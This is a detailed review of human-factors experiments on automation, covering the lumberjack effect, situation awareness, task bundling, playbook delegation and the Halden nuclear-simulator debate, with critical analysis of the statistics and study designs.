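The lumberjack effect takes its name from the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), a talk at NASA, Christopher Wickens illustrates it with an experiment on a simulated space robot arm. Participants had to move the arm to a target without hitting a table or entering a forbidden zone, judging its position from three camera views. Some worked by hand, some followed a line on the display that marked the correct path, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line.

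The automation worked perfectly during several hours of practice and six experimental trials. In those trials, performance improved with each increase in automation. On the seventh trial, the automation had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into the table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. People using the line did about as well on that trial as those working by hand, while people supervising the autopilot did much worse. Both groups using automation could see the same faulty line, so missing information doesn't easily explain the difference. Wickens argues that people look less at a process when a machine is running it.

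The broadest test of the effect is a meta-analysis that Wickens published in 2014 with Linda Onnasch, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for unpublished work. They included 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, and ranked the systems in each experiment by degree.

Few of the experiments gave effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks. For example, in an experiment comparing three degrees of automation, if every difference in performance was statistically significant, the worst condition ranked 1, the middle one 2 and the best 3. If only the best condition differed from the others, it ranked 3 and the others tied at 1.5. The researchers then used a correlation called Kendall's tau to measure how well the ranking by performance matched the ranking by degree of automation.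 Tau is +1 if the two orders agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Return-to-manual performance on the main task | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
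| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and performance after a failure got worse, which is consistent with the lumberjack effect. But the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the costs. The *p* values are one-tailed, so the researchers tested only for effects in the direction they expected. With the more usual two-tailed test, the values would be about 0.06 for return-to-manual performance and 0.10 for situation awareness.

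Results for situation awareness were also mixed. Five experiments found that it fell as automation increased, four found no effect, and two, the 1999 and 2004 experiments by Endsley and Kaber, found that it rose.

Tau measures how consistent a pattern is but not how large it is. A delay of half a second and a delay of a minute get the same rank if both are significant, and a large difference in a small experiment may count as a tie. The situation awareness category includes both answers to SAGAT questions and errors, such as following wrong advice, that the researchers took as signs of poor awareness. This makes the link between awareness and performance partly circular. Jamieson and Skraaning, who did not find the lumberjack effect among nuclear plant operators, doubt that the ranking method can support any conclusions about the degree of automation.

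### Where the costs rise

According to the meta-analysis, the drawbacks of automation increase sharply when it moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The researchers attributed this to people remembering and understanding more when they choose an action themselves. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever their ability to take over would matter.

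The figure of −0.90 is uncertain because only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance on the main task, and both came from a Berlin group that included Onnasch and Manzey. The other seven experiments on return-to-manual performance would average −0.17, half the published average. The robot-arm experiment supports the boundary, since the guidance line helped people assess the situation while the autopilot acted for them. The experiment with the moving boxes fits less well, because recovery depended more on who carried out the actions than on who selected them.

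The meta-analysis also found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. This cast doubt on the idea, encouraged by Endsley and Kiris's results, that a medium level of automation is best. Choosing a degree therefore requires the same break-even calculation as bundling.

### Students controlling simulated air traffic

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared systems on either side of the boundary in a larger experiment, using a task much like the example of the two airliners. The experimenters randomly assigned 204 students to two equal groups. The students first learned to find and resolve conflicts by hand. They then directed traffic for three half-hour sessions, usually with about eight aircraft in the sector, and also had to accept arriving aircraft and hand off departing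 ones.

In the group with less automation, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the students had to judge which ones were in conflict and intervene. In the group with more automation, the software resolved each conflict by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet as soon as the student accepted the second aircraft. It also added a line to a log on another screen.

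The sessions contained 30 conflicts and 18 near misses, which were pairs that came close but kept the required distance. The software handled 24 of the conflicts correctly. It failed to highlight or resolve the other six, so the students had to find and resolve these themselves.

Students with more automation took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, a statistically significant difference of 0.46 standard deviations (a small to medium effect). At 510 knots, a speed that aircraft flew in the simulation, an airliner covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, which is a third of the required separation. The times cover only the missed conflicts that students resolved, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they resolved (*p* = 0.14).

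The group with less automation also raised more false alarms, intervening more often when a pair would have passed safely. These students may therefore have been faster partly because they needed less evidence to intervene (a more liberal response criterion, in signal detection theory), not because they understood the traffic better. The experiment did not measure situation awareness, so this remains uncertain.

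The design also cannot separate the effect of automation from that of task aggregation. With more automation, the software detected the conflict, decided to intervene and changed the altitude in one step, and the student received a single line of text. With less automation, the student saw a highlighted pair, made a judgement, gave an order and saw the result. The slower group, which had more automation, therefore neither made the decision nor saw the events leading up to it. It also had less practice at judging converging pairs, which the other students had done throughout the three sessions.

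### Workload, fatigue and trust

Griffiths and colleagues also tested whether a person's state before the automation failed could predict a poor takeover. Every three minutes they paused the simulation and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. They compared these ratings with what happened at the next failure, which came an average of three minutes after the last rating.

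Students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. The odds of resolving it fell by a factor of 1.75 for each extra point of workload and 1.40 for each extra point of fatigue. A student who normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts would resolve about 70% with one extra point of workload. The odds were also lower for students who were more tired than the others, by a factor of 1.13 per point.

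Among the students with more automation, those who felt busier than usual resolved fewer missed conflicts. Average workload in this group was only slightly lower, and the difference was not significant. These results run against a common explanation of the out-of-the-loop problem, that automation leaves people with too little to do. An operator may be fully occupied by other tasks and still be out of touch with the automated one.

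Students with more automation trusted it more overall. Surprisingly, when a student's trust was above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict rose by a factor of 1.36. One possible explanation, suggested by Griffiths and colleagues, is that trust rises as people learn to predict what the automation will do, including where it will fail. In their 2022 experiment with the same highly automated system, people responded more slowly as their trust rose, and those who were not very tired responded faster as their fatigue rose. Neither finding reappeared in 2025, so there is not yet a reliable rule for using trust or fatigue ratings to adjust how much a system automates.

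### Advice, consent and veto

An experiment can isolate the effect of automating a choice by keeping the events separate while changing who makes the decision. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment close to this. Participants worked with four simulated uncrewed aircraft that photographed soldiers, and each soldier had to be marked as friendly, enemy or neutral.

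In the manual condition, the participant classified each soldier without help. In the advice condition, an aircraft suggested a classification, but the participant still had to select one. Under consent, the aircraft selected the classification and the participant had to confirm or change it. Under veto, the aircraft marked the soldier itself and the participant could change the result afterwards. Every participant worked under all four conditions, in varying orders.

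Comparing advice with consent is particularly useful because the aircraft takes over more of the choice under consent, while the number of steps hardly changes. In both, the participant opens each event and confirms a result. Moving from consent to veto also changes the participant's involvement in the sequence, because it removes the compulsory stop for approval.

The study's outcomes included mission performance, workload, stress and trust, but not situation awareness or recovery from a failure. The researchers analyzed data from 41 people after excluding eight, six of them because their trust ratings or the number of pictures they took themselves were unusually far from the average. Excluding those six made the remaining data less variable, but it may also have removed the people most likely to rely on the aircraft too much or too little.

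Rebensky and colleagues cite earlier work on uncrewed aircraft in which performance improved most when the automation needed the operator's consent to act. They suggest that manual control did not reduce operators' workload, while the highest level of automation left them too uninvolved. The earlier finding agrees with Endsley and Kiris's result but not with the meta-analysis, which did not find that a middle level of automation is generally best.

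### Monitoring cars and drones

Awareness can also vary a lot when the degree of automation stays the same. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), Wang, Xing and colleagues at Cranfield University asked 18 students and research staff to monitor a simulated self-driving car and an autonomous drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles or drones converged on the one being monitored. Participants then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order.

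Participants monitored the scene using four camera views, a vest that vibrated to indicate the position of each hazard, or both. The screens were off when participants used only the vest. After each trial, they rated their awareness using SART and their workload using a standard questionnaire.

| Average SART score | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
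| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car. Hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, and the car from eight positions at one height. The vest raised awareness ratings without significantly changing workload.

With cameras only, the SART score was 5.3 points lower for the drone than for the car. SART subtracts ratings of demand, and higher demand ratings lowered the score by 5.6 points. Lower ratings of understanding lowered it by another 2.1, while higher ratings of attention raised it by 2.4. Most of the apparent loss of awareness therefore came from people finding the scene more demanding.

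The advantage of the vest is also hard to interpret. Participants had to find the hazards themselves when using the cameras, whereas the vest pointed them out. The vest therefore automated some of the information gathering, and its benefit may have come from that rather than from the sense of touch. This would fit the meta-analysis's finding that automating the early stages does less harm. But Wang and colleagues analysed the participants' ratings, not the accuracy of their reports, and the vest never gave a wrong signal. Participants may have felt well informed because the vest had clearly signalled the answer.

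### Novices, short sessions and frequent failures

Laboratory experiments let researchers assign people to conditions at random, make the automation fail at the same point for everyone, and know exactly what the right response was, which studies of real work rarely allow. Other researchers can also repeat them. When Griffiths and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment, the response times and accuracy of the highly automated group closely matched the earlier results, but the findings on trust and fatigue did not recur.

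Most of the participants are novices. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, and only three used experts. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the results, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect. Students might do worse than professionals because they have less knowledge to fall back on when the automation fails. The experiments are also a poor test of Bainbridge's warning that skill fades without use, because students have no long-practised skill to lose and an hour or two of automation is too short for skill to fade.

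Failures are also far more frequent in these experiments than would be acceptable in a real system. In Endsley and Kaber's trials with failures, the automation was unavailable for three minutes in every ten, and in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment it missed one conflict in five. People who have just seen a failure expect another, and Wickens argues that they respond worst to the first one, when it is a complete surprise. Experiments with many failures therefore probably underestimate how badly operators respond to a first failure after years of reliable service.

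Researchers have a practical reason for using frequent failures, because automation that fails only once gives them only one observation of a takeover per participant. Suppose more automation raises the share of people who miss the failure from 50% to 70%. An experiment would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the share rose from 5% to 10%, the experiment would need about 435 people in each group, more than four times as many as Griffiths and colleagues had.

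## Experiments on which steps are combined or divided

Most laboratory experiments on automation vary how much the machine does, which also changes how the steps are grouped. Fewer study the grouping more directly, by stopping the machine partway through a sequence or letting people command several steps at once.

### Leaving the last step to the pilot

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested whether pilots do better when automation finishes a sequence or stops just before the end. Twelve pilots, with about 100 to 5,500 hours of flying experience, did three tasks at once in a single-seat simulator. They steered along a path drawn on the display, reset any of five lights and four gauges that went wrong, and attacked ground targets. They had to find each target, identify it as a cube, sphere or pyramid, choose the weapon that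 would destroy that shape, and fire.

Hancock automated only the targeting. In manual trials, the pilot did all the targeting. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and chose the weapon, and the pilot checked the choice and fired. With full automation, the computer also fired. Pilots still had reason to watch because they knew they would have to report afterwards how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly.

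Pilots responded to a faulty light or gauge in an average of 3.28 seconds with partial automation and 3.81 seconds with full automation. Steering, however, was most accurate when the computer did all the targeting, less accurate with partial automation and least accurate in the manual trials. Pilots' ratings of their workload did not differ between the conditions.

Hancock reports larger steering errors in the manual trials, but the printed averages are 1.19 for manual trials and 1.37 for automated trials, and a higher number should mean more error. The two averages may have been swapped, because Hancock consistently describes the manual errors as larger.

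Both differences between partial and full automation were only just significant. The test statistics were 2.28 for response time and 2.25 for steering, and the threshold with 12 pilots is 2.20. Response times did not differ significantly between manual and automated trials, so it is unclear whether partial automation made pilots faster or full automation made them slower. Based on these results, Hancock recommends leaving the release of weapons to the pilot. This recommendation depends on whether noticing a fault half a second sooner matters more than steering accurately, which Hancock acknowledges is hard to judge.

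The pilots seem to have followed the automated task well. On the last target of each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon, and after full automation only one pilot miscounted the correct hits. However, these trials lasted six minutes, a target appeared about once a minute, and the pilots expected to be asked for the count. Their attention to the targeting may explain their slower responses to lights and gauges, since under full automation they had no cue for when to look at it.

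Leaving the firing to the pilot kept some of the work manual and created a hold point, where an automated sequence stops until a person lets it continue. Either change could explain the faster responses.

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), a summary of research for the US Air Force, describes an experiment with a hold point in the middle of a sequence, where the same problem arises. A person supervising several drones can become disoriented when switching from one drone's camera to another's. The researchers built an aid that moved the view out of the first camera, up to about 12,000 feet above the second drone, and down into the second camera. In the automatic version, the view paused at the top for two seconds. In the semi-automatic version, the operator could look around from the top until they pressed a button to continue.

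The results supported using a transition instead of an instant cut, and suggested that operators should control its middle part. But this control also let operators spend longer looking at the wider area. Ruff and Calhoun note that a longer automatic pause might work just as well.

### Accepting a complete route

Planning a route is a composite task, because a planner could choose each leg separately. Jessica Marquez and Mary Cummings found that automatically proposed routes improved performance but lowered situation awareness. A planner who builds a route leg by leg has to look at the area around each leg, while one who receives a finished route can accept it after checking only that it looks reasonable. The loss of awareness might therefore come from not making the choices or from receiving them all at once.

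People can check a proposal more carefully, but this takes time. In another experiment that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, participants planned routes for one or three simulated drones at three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high because they spent time verifying the advice, which was sometimes wrong. Ruff and Calhoun concluded that the interface needs to communicate the automation's reasons efficiently.

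A complete proposal can thus either take time to check or reduce people's awareness, depending on how carefully they check it. Time savings measured in an experiment may be misleading if participants have learned that they can accept proposals without looking closely. A fairer comparison would include the time needed to check a route well enough to catch a realistic error.

### How a play works

Plays let the operator decide how much to hand over in one order. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, applied the idea to uncrewed combat aircraft and argued that it would suit uncrewed land, sea and space vehicles equally well. Calling a play by name works only if the operator and the software use the same description of how each task divides into smaller ones, which Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing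 flexible interaction between humans and automation*, call a shared hierarchical task model. The operator can then delegate at any level of the hierarchy, from a whole mission to a single action.

A play for the two crossing airliners might work like this:

1. The controller calls "pass behind" and selects the two airliners.
2. The controller sets limits. For example, the airliners must stay at least 7 miles apart, neither may change altitude, and the one that turns must be back on its route within ten minutes.
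3. The software works out the details, including when to turn, how far to turn and when to turn back. If nothing fits the limits, it tells the controller before it sends anything to a pilot.
4. The controller either sends the whole play or opens it to see its parts. If the controller makes the turn smaller, the software recalculates the later steps.

A controller with little time can send the play as it stands, while one who doubts part of it can take over that part and leave the rest to the software. The amount of aggregation and automation in a play therefore depends on how the controller uses it. The controller can send it as a single order without examining it or rewrite the plan step by step.

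The limits matter because the software decides whatever the operator leaves open, and an operator who specified everything would lose the benefit of delegating. If the controller forgets to rule out a change of altitude, the software might resolve the conflict by sending an airliner down to 26,000 feet, where there is a third aircraft. The order would be valid, but the result might still surprise the controller. The controller could find the problem by opening the play before sending it, but would need some reason to open it.

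Plays also work best in situations their designers expected. If no play fits, the operator has to adapt one or give detailed instructions, and may be out of practice at both. A test that includes only situations with a suitable play would miss this problem.

### Plays in a game of capture the flag

The main early test of plays was a simulated game of capture the flag, which Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) describe in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. The interface, a simple version of Miller's playbook, let them call plays, which were automated behaviours, or control robots manually by setting points for them to travel to.

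In the first experiment, participants with the delegation interface won more often and finished sooner when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, they performed best when they could use both plays and manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload. The advantage therefore came from being able to switch between large and small orders, not simply from delegating more.

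The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract an order could be and in whether a participant could assign a play to one robot or to several at once. Interfaces that allowed more kinds of order led to better performance with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight. One possible reason is that deciding how to give an order takes attention, and participants with eight robots had none to spare.

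Eight is not a general limit, however. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, cites an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which people could manage 16 missiles before their performance got worse. Other researchers found lower limits, and people could often supervise fewer vehicles when each one needed more manual control.

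The third experiment also involved two kinds of bundling. A more abstract order combines several steps, such as travelling to a place and then guarding it, and an order to several robots combines vehicles that may all be doing the same thing. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, in which a person uses plays to manage sub-teams of robots.

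These two kinds of bundling could affect awareness differently. An operator whose order combines steps may lose track of how far a robot has got, while one whose order combines robots may know what the group is doing but not notice that one member has stopped. A display of the play's overall progress would help with the first problem but could hide the fact that a robot has stopped.

The capture-the-flag results cover winning, speed and workload, but a participant could win while knowing little about any single robot. An experiment by Stubbs and colleagues, also described in Chen and colleagues' review, provides some evidence about understanding. Some participants in an exploration task had a "robot proxy", a software agent that helped them plan and also supervised less autonomous robots. These participants performed better and had more accurate mental models of what the robot team could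 do.

Adding a layer between people and robots therefore does not always reduce understanding. But knowing what robots can do is different from knowing what they are doing now. The proxy might have improved people's knowledge of the robots' abilities without helping someone who suddenly had to take over a robot.

### How many tasks people put in one message

In the capture-the-flag game, the designers decided what each play contained. In *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation*, Brown, Folger and colleagues (2021) instead counted how many tasks people chose to combine. Twenty participants at the US Naval Postgraduate School fought simulated forest fires in a game called C3Fire. They typed messages to a simulated automated partner that could refill their fire engines and water trucks. A researcher in another room played the partner by following a script.

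Each participant played three ten-minute scenarios on the same map, which the researchers rotated each time. The partner became more capable in each scenario.

| Scenario | Refills allowed per message | The partner's other abilities | Median number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Acknowledging orders | 14 |
| 2 | Up to two | Warning when trucks were low on water | 15 |
| 3 | Up to three | Asking permission to refill more trucks | 15 |

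Participants sent about the same number of messages throughout, but the median number of tasks they handed over rose from 14 in the first scenario to 20.5 in the third. The increases from the first scenario to the second and third were significant, but the difference between the second and third was not (*p* = 0.20).

In the third scenario, the medians work out to about 1.4 tasks per message, less than half the maximum of three, so a larger maximum does not necessarily lead to larger bundles. People may rarely have had three trucks that needed water at once, or may have wanted to see the result of one order before giving the next.

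Brown and colleagues recommend that designers of future military helicopters let crews combine tasks in one message. The experiment shows that people will use this ability, but not that it helps them, since workload and firefighting performance stayed almost constant across the scenarios. Success depended mainly on finding a good firefighting strategy. However, participants handed over more tasks without feeling busier, which could be useful in a job where delegating more leads to better results.

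Besides the change in bundling, the partner gave more warnings and suggestions in the later scenarios, and every participant played the scenarios in the same order. Brown and colleagues fixed the order because moving from a capable partner to a less capable one might have confused people. As a result, they could not separate the effects of a larger bundle, a more capable partner, and practice.

The clearest finding about awareness was unplanned. During each scenario, a second fire started and the partner reported it in the chat window, with no sound or other alert. Only 40% of the first ten participants noticed the message. Those who missed it reported low workload towards the end because they thought there was little left to do. For the other ten participants, a researcher in the room pointed out the message if they had not noticed it by the fifth minute. With this change, reported workload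 no longer differed significantly between the scenarios.

Low workload can therefore be a sign that someone has missed a problem. On SART, someone who does not know about a second fire would probably report less demand, which would raise their awareness score. Brown and colleagues did not use SART, but their participants show how a self-rating of awareness could be too high.

### Automating neighbouring steps differently

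Two further experiments in Ruff and Calhoun's summary suggest that automating some steps and leaving others to the operator also has a drawback. A designer might do this because combining steps can hide information. Participants supervised several simulated drones that took photographs. Whenever new photographs were needed, participants divided the work among the drones and then changed the drones' routes. Each task had a low-automation version and a high-automation version.

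In the first experiment, participants completed both tasks faster, on average, when the tasks had similar levels of automation. They reported fairly low workload, so the researchers ran a second experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Participants again performed better across several tasks when the levels of automation were similar.

The second experiment also gave evidence of mode errors, in which a person does something that would be right if the automation were in a different state. For example, a participant who has just let the software divide up the work might wait for it to change the routes too, even though that task is now theirs.

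This comparison is unusually helpful because the total amount of automation was the same on both sides. The two matched conditions (low–low and high–high) together contained two tasks with low automation and two with high automation, as did the two mixed conditions (low–high and high–low). The difference in performance must therefore have come from how the automation was arranged.

The experiments do not show that neighbouring steps should always have the same level of automation. They measured how well participants performed the tasks, and a fully automated pair of steps could still be harder to take over after a failure. Clearer signals about who is responsible for the next step might also reduce mode errors without changing which steps are automated. Still, alternating steps between the machine and the person may be more confusing than having either do all of them, even though it seems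 like a safe compromise.

### Handing over whole flights

Another way to avoid dividing a sequence is to give the machine every step for some cases and the person every step for the rest. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have studied this approach in air traffic control. The controller delegates whole flights to software and handles the others entirely, rather than having the software perform one function, such as detecting conflicts, for every aircraft.

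Under this arrangement, controllers still practise the whole job, from spotting a conflict to checking that the pilot complies, so their skills should fade less than if the same step were automated for every aircraft. It is also simple to state who is responsible for each aircraft.

However, it creates a new kind of conflict, in which the controller directs one of two crossing aircraft and the software directs the other. If both aircraft turn, the turns might cancel out, and if neither turns, the conflict remains. A rule could settle this, for example by requiring the software always to give way. But the controller would still need to know where the automated aircraft was going and whether it had begun to give way.

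The number of these mixed pairs can be large. With *n* aircraft in a sector, of which the software controls *k*, there are *k*(*n* − *k*) pairs under different control. The software can handle a pair entirely by itself only if it controls both aircraft, which is true of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. For a sector with 12 aircraft, the numbers are:

| Flights under software | Pairs under the controller alone | Mixed pairs | Pairs under software alone |
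|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 36 | 27 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 36 | 15 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 36 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 66 |

Delegating half of the flights removes only 15 of the 66 pairs (23%) from the controller's concern. The other 51 still concern the controller, and 36 of them require coordination with the software. Delegating three-quarters of the flights removes 36 pairs (55%).

These figures assume that every pair of flights is equally likely to conflict, which is not realistic. A controller could reduce the number of mixed conflicts by delegating flights that cross few others, such as those at altitudes with little traffic. The benefit of delegating by flight therefore depends on which flights the software receives as well as how many.

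### Separating bundling from automation

No published experiment appears to vary the size of a bundle while keeping the degree of automation constant. The third capture-the-flag experiment comes close, because assigning a play to several robots changes the size of the order without changing what each robot does. But its main result compares flexible interfaces with restricted ones, and an order to more robots is not the same as an order with more steps. The experiments with neighbouring tasks keep the overall amount of automation constant but change how it is arranged, rather than how many steps the operator sees as one.

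An experiment could separate the effects of bundling and automation by using the six-step version of the airliner example. In every condition, software would compose and send the message and monitor the result. The conditions would differ in whether the controller or the software chooses the new altitude, and in whether reports come after each step or all together at the end. The table shows what the controller would probably know in each condition if the earlier predictions about both effects are right.

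| Who chooses the altitude | A report after each step | One report at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Knows the reason for the choice and the current progress | Knows the reason but may not know the progress |
| Software | Can follow the progress but may not grasp the reason | May know neither |

The final report would need to contain everything in the six separate reports. Otherwise, the experiment would test the effect of leaving information out as well as grouping it. The software should also not wait for approval between steps, because approving steps would give the controller more of the work. Another group could receive the same step-by-step reports but approve each step, to measure the effect of the approvals.

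The failure has to be possible in all four conditions. For example, the pilot could misread a correct message and descend to the wrong altitude, while the software wrongly records that the aircraft has complied. Having the software choose a bad altitude would not work, because the controller chooses the altitude in two of the conditions. Each participant should experience the failure only once, after many successful runs, so that it comes as a surprise.

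The researchers would measure how long participants took to notice and correct the error, and how often they interfered with correct runs. To test whether bundling frees attention for the rest of the sector, they could also freeze the simulation in earlier runs and ask participants about the automated conflict and the other traffic.

Such an experiment would need about 150 participants across its four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if bundling slowed responses by 0.46 standard deviations, the same as the difference between Griffiths and colleagues' two groups. It would need about 600 to have the same chance of detecting that bundling does more harm when the software makes the choice, if the extra harm is also 0.46 standard deviations. Researchers could plausibly recruit that many students, but probably not that many working controllers.

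## Simulator studies with professional operators

Most people in the laboratory experiments were new to the task. Researchers can check those results with professionals by having licensed nuclear power plant operators run a realistic simulated plant, where researchers can safely make equipment fail.

### Control rooms that run their own procedures

A full-scope simulator models all the plant systems that operators monitor and control from the main control room, so a fault in one system affects the others as it would in a real plant. The Norwegian research institute IFE has three in its laboratory at Halden. They represent a pressurised-water plant, a Swedish boiling-water plant and an imagined plant with 12 small reactors. One version of the boiling-water model contains about 1,700 valves and 160 pumps and fans. Professional crews work in the control room while researchers run the scenarios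 and watch from a gallery.

Operators do much of their work by following written procedures. The steps might be to open a valve, check that the pressure has fallen, close the valve and check that it has closed. A computerised procedure system can display these steps, compare them with the plant's readings, or carry them out. If it carries out the whole procedure, it turns many subtasks into one composite task.

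*Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015) uses a five-level scale for nuclear plants: fully manual, shared control, operation by consent, operation by exception and fully automatic. In operation by consent, the automation waits for the operator's approval before each action, while in operation by exception the operator can only veto. The procedure may have the same steps in both cases, but the operator can experience it as a series of decisions in the first and as a single event in the second.

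### The Halden experiment on automated procedures

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect in a full-scope simulator. The data came from a 2002 experiment at Halden that had other aims. Eight crews of three licensed operators each worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedures.

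Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system. The test took about 30 minutes and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves, which control the larger relief valves, and checking that every relief valve had closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The automation could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The crew had to close a separate block valve to seal off the leak.

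The stuck valve caused problems twice more. First, the researchers introduced a disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical failure, in which the relief system helped keep the plant safe. Later, the reactor shut down automatically, which set off the relief system again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant and a rapid fall in temperature. The scenario had four variants, each with a different stuck valve and a different disturbance, and the researchers randomly matched them to the four degrees of automation.

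| Measure | Change as automation increased |
|---|---|
| Response time | No significant change |
| Task performance | No significant change |
| Workload | No significant change |
| Situation awareness | Improved |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Got worse |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties | Got worse |

The lumberjack effect predicts that more automation lowers workload but reduces situation awareness and worsens performance when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning found none of these effects, and they advised designers to be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

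In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a smaller experiment from 2002, in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. This is weak evidence that the automation did no harm, because the reported statistics imply only six participants. Most were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and could ignore the procedure system.

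### Whether the automation failed

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections in the same issue of *Human Factors*. One was that the automation had not failed. A valve in the plant had stuck, but the procedure system stayed available and did not recommend a wrong step. If a system helps operators manage faults and keeps working, more automation might well improve their response.

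Endsley, who supported the other four objections, rejected this one because many real automation failures resemble the stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning also favour a broader definition of automation failure that includes cases where the automation works as designed but something it depends on has broken.

The stuck valve tests whether people using automated procedures can handle a fault in the plant, which is a practical question for designers, but not what happens when the procedure system misleads them. The automation could not proceed past the stuck valve, which gave the crew a strong cue that something was wrong. A system that wrongly recorded all the valves as closed and continued would not have given them that cue.

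Jamieson and Skraaning classified the result differently in two articles. In their 2018 article, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they listed the experiment's lack of effect under routine performance and left the column for return-to-manual performance empty. In the later article, they treated the same result as failure performance.

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment had no separate measure of routine performance. The objection is valid, because measuring only failure performance cannot show whether there is a trade-off between the two.

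### What the awareness questionnaire measured

The improvement in situation awareness, the experiment's most surprising result, was measured with an unusual questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant measurements, such as pressures or temperatures, from 1 to 6. The researchers then calculated how often the operators agreed with plant experts about which ones mattered. A test for a steady rise in agreement across the four degrees of automation gave *p* = 0.01, but a test for any difference among them gave weaker evidence (*p* = 0.05).

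Wickens and colleagues objected that operators can know a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought the answers might partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out things they had not understood when they needed to act.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of awareness has been validated well enough for this kind of work, and that freezing the simulation might disrupt it. The operators dealt with the stuck valve throughout the scenario, so they were not trying to recall an isolated event. The questionnaire was a cheaper substitute for an eye-tracking measure. In two earlier studies, scores on the eye-tracking measure had correlated at about 0.5 with those from a freeze-and-question technique. Jamieson and Skraaning also pointed out that the meta-analysis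 behind the lumberjack effect had itself accepted indirect measures of awareness.

However, the correlations support the eye-tracking measure, not the questionnaire that replaced it. The indirect measures in the meta-analysis don't make the questionnaire more accurate. The questionnaire scores probably reflect whether operators understood what mattered in the incident, which is part of comprehension, but they can't show whether a crew knew the valve was open when that knowledge was useful.

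Endsley also wrongly took the overlap between the four conditions' confidence intervals for awareness as a sign that the differences were doubtful. The intervals include lasting differences between operators. The statistical test removes these by comparing each operator with themselves, since every operator worked under all four conditions.

By contrast, the operators themselves reported poorer cooperation with the automation and more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues argued that these ratings deserved more weight because the questions were directly about the problem under study. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with the automation or a dislike of it. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, suggested that experts may sense when a busier or less familiar situation would exceed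 their capacity, even if their performance has not yet suffered. The ratings are some evidence against the idea that more automation simply left operators better informed, though they can't establish that the crews were slower.

### What eight crews can show

Wickens and colleagues' remaining objection was that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in performance. Suppose more automation slows crews by 0.46 standard deviations, the difference that Griffiths and colleagues found between their two groups of students. If a crew's results under two degrees of automation correlate at 0.5, an experiment with eight crews has only about a 20% chance of detecting that difference. If crews are more consistent and the correlation is 0.8, the chance rises to about 43%.

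The problem affects the performance results more than the awareness result. Each crew received one performance score, while operators answered the awareness questionnaire individually, and the reported statistics imply that about 22 of them did so. This may be one reason the experiment detected a change in awareness but not in performance.

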